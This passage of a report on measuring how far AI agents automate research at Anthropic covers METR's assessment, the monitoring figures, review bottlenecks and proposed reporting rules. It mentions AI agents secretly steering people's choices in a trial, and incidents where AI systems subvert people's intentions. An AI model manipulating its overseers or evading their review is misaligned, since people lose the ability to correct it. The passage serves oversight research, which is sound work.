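The figure can show how fast models get better, but not whether people or agents made the improvements. It also describes only the first stage of training. Later stages, such as reinforcement learning, can make a model much more useful without improving its predictions of ordinary text.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

A company's own figures are hard to trust without an outside check. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, carried out the most extensive check so far and published it on 5 November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent more than eleven weeks on the assessment, held about 15 interviews and took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models.

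METR estimated how fast Anthropic's models were improving, not what share of the work they did. It concluded that they were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is an index of scores on many benchmarks. Anthropic's scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

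This interval covers only part of the uncertainty. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates between 1.1 and 2.9, and including every developer's models gave 1.4. METR suggested that the index may have underrated Anthropic's earlier models, or that other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, to explain the lower figure.

METR guessed that AI caused most of the acceleration, perhaps 80 per cent. On the simplest reading, Anthropic would have progressed at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI's contribution, and AI raised this to 2 times. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models had not caused the acceleration, but it thought that causes other than AI had probably mattered in late 2025. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI was speeding up research mainly by assisting people, which is consistent with an index that puts most work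 at AL3.

Readers cannot check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR disclosed that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR was allowed to state its main conclusions, disclose the redactions, and say whether its findings depended on the redacted information. It included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

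According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the redactions covered the detailed description of the data and the analysis of possible bottlenecks. The missing bottleneck analysis is a serious loss, because METR warned that progress could speed up further partly because it had seen no strong bottlenecks. METR was not confident about this, and had changed its mind about several possible bottlenecks as it received more data. Pistillo and colleagues add that a planned check of how much computing power Anthropic gave to safety work was dropped midway.

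Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. The second reason makes public measurement difficult, because the evidence that would best explain why research has sped up may also be the most useful to a competitor.

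### Share, speed and control

By November 2026 there were at least five different figures for AI's effect on Anthropic.

| What it measures | Figure | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Share of R&D work led by Claude | 26% | Under 1% in February |
| Hours of interactive agents | 6 for each employee hour | No earlier figure |
| Code added to the company's programs per day | 8 times as much | 2021 to 2024 |
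| Productivity, as reported by users of the best internal model | About 12 times as high | Their guess at how they would do without AI |
| Speed at which models improve | About 2 times as fast | March 2024 to October 2025 |

The productivity figure is probably the weakest. It comes from informal Slack polls and interviews, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR (2026) objected to the small sample and question framing of a staff survey that Anthropic had used as evidence in an earlier risk report, and noted that people find it hard to estimate such effects accurately.

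The figure for code is more solid, but coding is only part of research. Kwa (2026), who works at METR, nevertheless argued that coding agents alone must have more than doubled what a researcher at Anthropic gets done. Some of his colleagues disagree. His argument assumes that the code is as good and as concise as before. If an agent wrote ten lines where a person would have written five, the output would look twice as large.

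Even if researchers really are several times as productive, models need not improve several times as fast. An experiment might take 20 days: five to design, five to program and ten to run on the company's chips. If AI reduces the programming time to almost nothing, the experiment takes 15 days and the company can complete a third more experiments in the same period. If AI also does this for the design, the experiment takes ten days. AI then leads two of the three stages and research goes twice as fast as at the start, but writing code even faster would barely help.

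Automating the design stage saved as many days as automating the programming stage, but it raised the pace by half instead of a third. Pistillo and colleagues use this pattern, known in computing as Amdahl's law, to argue that companies will be increasingly tempted to automate whatever people still do. Wilmers and colleagues found that human attention had already become the bottleneck at Anthropic. Even employees in non-technical jobs would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced.

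Research can also speed up while AI's share of the work stays the same, for example if a person discovers a better training method. Speed and share therefore need separate measures.

Human control is a third quantity, separate from AI's share of the work and the speed at which models improve. Whatever the levels of those two, staff may approve agents' work at a glance, like the insurer's five reviewers. Anthropic published separate figures on oversight. In August, about 30,000 agents were at work at any one time on its most-used internal platform, and an automatic monitor checked every action before it was taken. It blocked more than 20,000 that month, or one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions. A second monitor checked records of the agents' work afterwards and flagged about 100,000 a week, of which people read about 50.

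The second monitor flagged one or two records in every thousand, so there must have been between 50 and 100 million records a week. The people doing the monitoring read at most one record in a million, not counting what employees read while supervising agents in their ordinary work. At AL4 someone is supposed to approve the output, but the monitoring figures do not measure how carefully they do it.

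### Execution, review and decisions

Pistillo and colleagues proposed measuring these parts of the work separately. They call the process by which companies pass research to AI agents the "handoff", and divide it into execution, review and decision-making. They split decision-making into setting the direction of research and authorising steps that would be costly or hard to reverse. The resulting four parts are close to Fama and Jensen's four steps.

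| Part of the work | Examples | Position in November 2026 | Some of the proposed measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Execution | Writing research code, preparing training data | AI writes more than 90% of the code that Anthropic adds | Existing figures, such as the share of code |
| Review | Checking agents' plans, work and behaviour | AI does most of it and people see a small selection | Share of deliberately planted flaws that nobody catches; time from an action to its repair |
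| Direction-setting | Choosing research questions and experiments | People set the general direction | Automation level of each category of task; computing power that agents can use without permission |
| Authorisation | Approving a large training run or the release of a model | People decide | A list of decisions reserved for people; share of planted bad proposals that they reject |

Existing figures mainly measure the automation of execution, and they are getting close to their maximum. A company whose agents already write more than 90 per cent of its code can automate much more of its research without that figure changing much. The proposal therefore concentrates on review and decisions.

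Planted flaws would test reviewers just as planted errors would test the insurer's claims handlers. Airport security tests its staff in a similar way, by projecting fake images of weapons onto their X-ray screens. Outside testers have tried this on the companies' AI monitors, but Pistillo and colleagues found no published test of the people who review what the monitors flag. They admit that a test may overstate performance, since reviewers can behave differently when they suspect they are being tested.

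Timing matters because an agent keeps working until somebody stops it. In one incident OpenAI described, its monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began to look at it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. Averages may also hide what happens in a crisis. If one incident produced 5,000 flags and people kept reviewing 50 a week, clearing them would take almost two years. A company would presumably move more staff to reviewing, but nobody outside the company knows how quickly it could do so.

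The worry about authorisation is that people may keep only formal authority. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which, 86 per cent of the time, people chose the option that their AI agent secretly favoured. It is hard to say how much the agents influenced them without knowing how often they would have chosen that option anyway. A better test would be to plant bad proposals and see whether people reject them.

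The rise to 26 per cent does not show that companies are increasingly handing over important decisions, such as whether to deploy a model, although the report's summary interprets it that way. A person still approves the output at AL4, and the index covers research work in general. The body of the report more accurately describes decision-making as the part that companies have handed over least, with people still responsible for consequential approvals.

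### What a company-wide share can hide

A stronger objection, from Pistillo and colleagues, is that the 26 per cent is a share of all the company's research, so it does not show how the AI-led tasks are distributed.

Suppose a company has ten lines of research with ten tasks each, and AI leads 26 of the 100 tasks. AI might lead two or three tasks in every line, so that people do a good part of the work everywhere. Or it might lead all 20 tasks in two lines and six tasks spread over the other eight. The company would report 26 per cent in both cases, but in the second, agents could be improving its models in two areas with people only making requests and approving results.

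Pistillo and colleagues recommend that companies report a level for each category of task. These levels would not be enough to show whether AI leads every task in a line of research, because each line runs through many categories, from choosing an experiment to analysing it, and each category combines tasks from many lines. Pistillo and colleagues therefore also want companies to flag any line in which AI leads every task. The flag avoids the need to choose an aggregation rule, but somebody has to decide where one line of research ends and the next begins. A company could avoid a flag by defining its lines broadly enough that each includes at least one task led by a person.

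They describe such a line as a closed loop, which is a slight overstatement when its tasks are at AL4, because a person still supervises and approves. The level does not show how much that person contributes, so this has to be tested with the planted flaws.

According to Pistillo and colleagues, Epoch AI's list includes research decisions, such as which experiment to run next and whether to commit large amounts of computing power, but not safety decisions, such as whether to relax the monitoring of agents. Even complete ratings could not show that an agent had taken over a decision that is not on the list.

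### Measuring the organisation

Some effects of automation do not show up in any single task. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, astrangeattractor introduced a March 2026 proposal to track the wider consequences of automating AI research, such as whether safety research keeps pace with dangerous capabilities and whether people lose oversight of the research. The proposed metrics include the share of a company's R&D spending that goes to capital instead of labour, how researchers spend their time, and incidents in which AI systems subvert what people intended.

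Suppose a company spends $900 million a year on computing and $100 million on researchers' pay, so that capital's share of the total is 90 per cent. If agents take over work that the company would have hired people for, the share should rise. Calculating this share doesn't require anyone to judge which tasks AI leads, and accountants can check it. But the share also rises when the company buys more chips for training, even if its researchers do the same work as before.

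Records of how researchers spend their time can help distinguish these cases. If they used to spend half the week programming and now spend most of it reading agents' work, the organisation has changed in a way that a measure based on a fixed set of tasks would miss. Wilmers and colleagues found changes of this kind at Anthropic, where a smaller share of the technical positions being hired for were junior and managers had begun to value judgment more and technical expertise less. The smaller share of junior positions also revives Bainbridge's worry about the skills of the next generation.

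Counting incidents is the most direct way to find out whether control has failed, but a company with poor monitoring might report fewer incidents than one with good monitoring. The count is therefore informative only alongside a measure of what share of incidents the monitoring catches.

### Rules that depend on these measurements

Companies have so far published automation levels voluntarily. Pistillo and colleagues write that the California Government Operations Agency, in a November 2026 report to the state's governor, recommended making similar reporting mandatory. Pistillo and colleagues want the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, a US government body, to write a common standard. They found that existing and proposed laws on advanced AI mostly do not require specific information about how much of their research companies have handed to agents.

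Anthropic's safety policy uses the speed of progress instead of levels of automation. One of its thresholds is progress that AI has "dramatically accelerated". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the models the company had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the policy's early-warning threshold. By November, Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted by thezvi, thought the company had passed the point of dramatic acceleration. Anthropic told investors that month that it might soon reach that point.

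A threshold for speed is closer to what people fear than a threshold for the share of tasks, but it is harder to apply. METR's range of 1.3 to 3 could mean mild or extreme acceleration, and someone has to decide how much of it to attribute to AI. Automation levels are easier to collect, which makes them attractive for a reporting rule. The rule would have to specify which staff a company samples, when it updates the basket of tasks, who rates the tasks and what counts as AL5. Otherwise, two companies could work in the same way and one could report no autonomous research while the other reported a lot.
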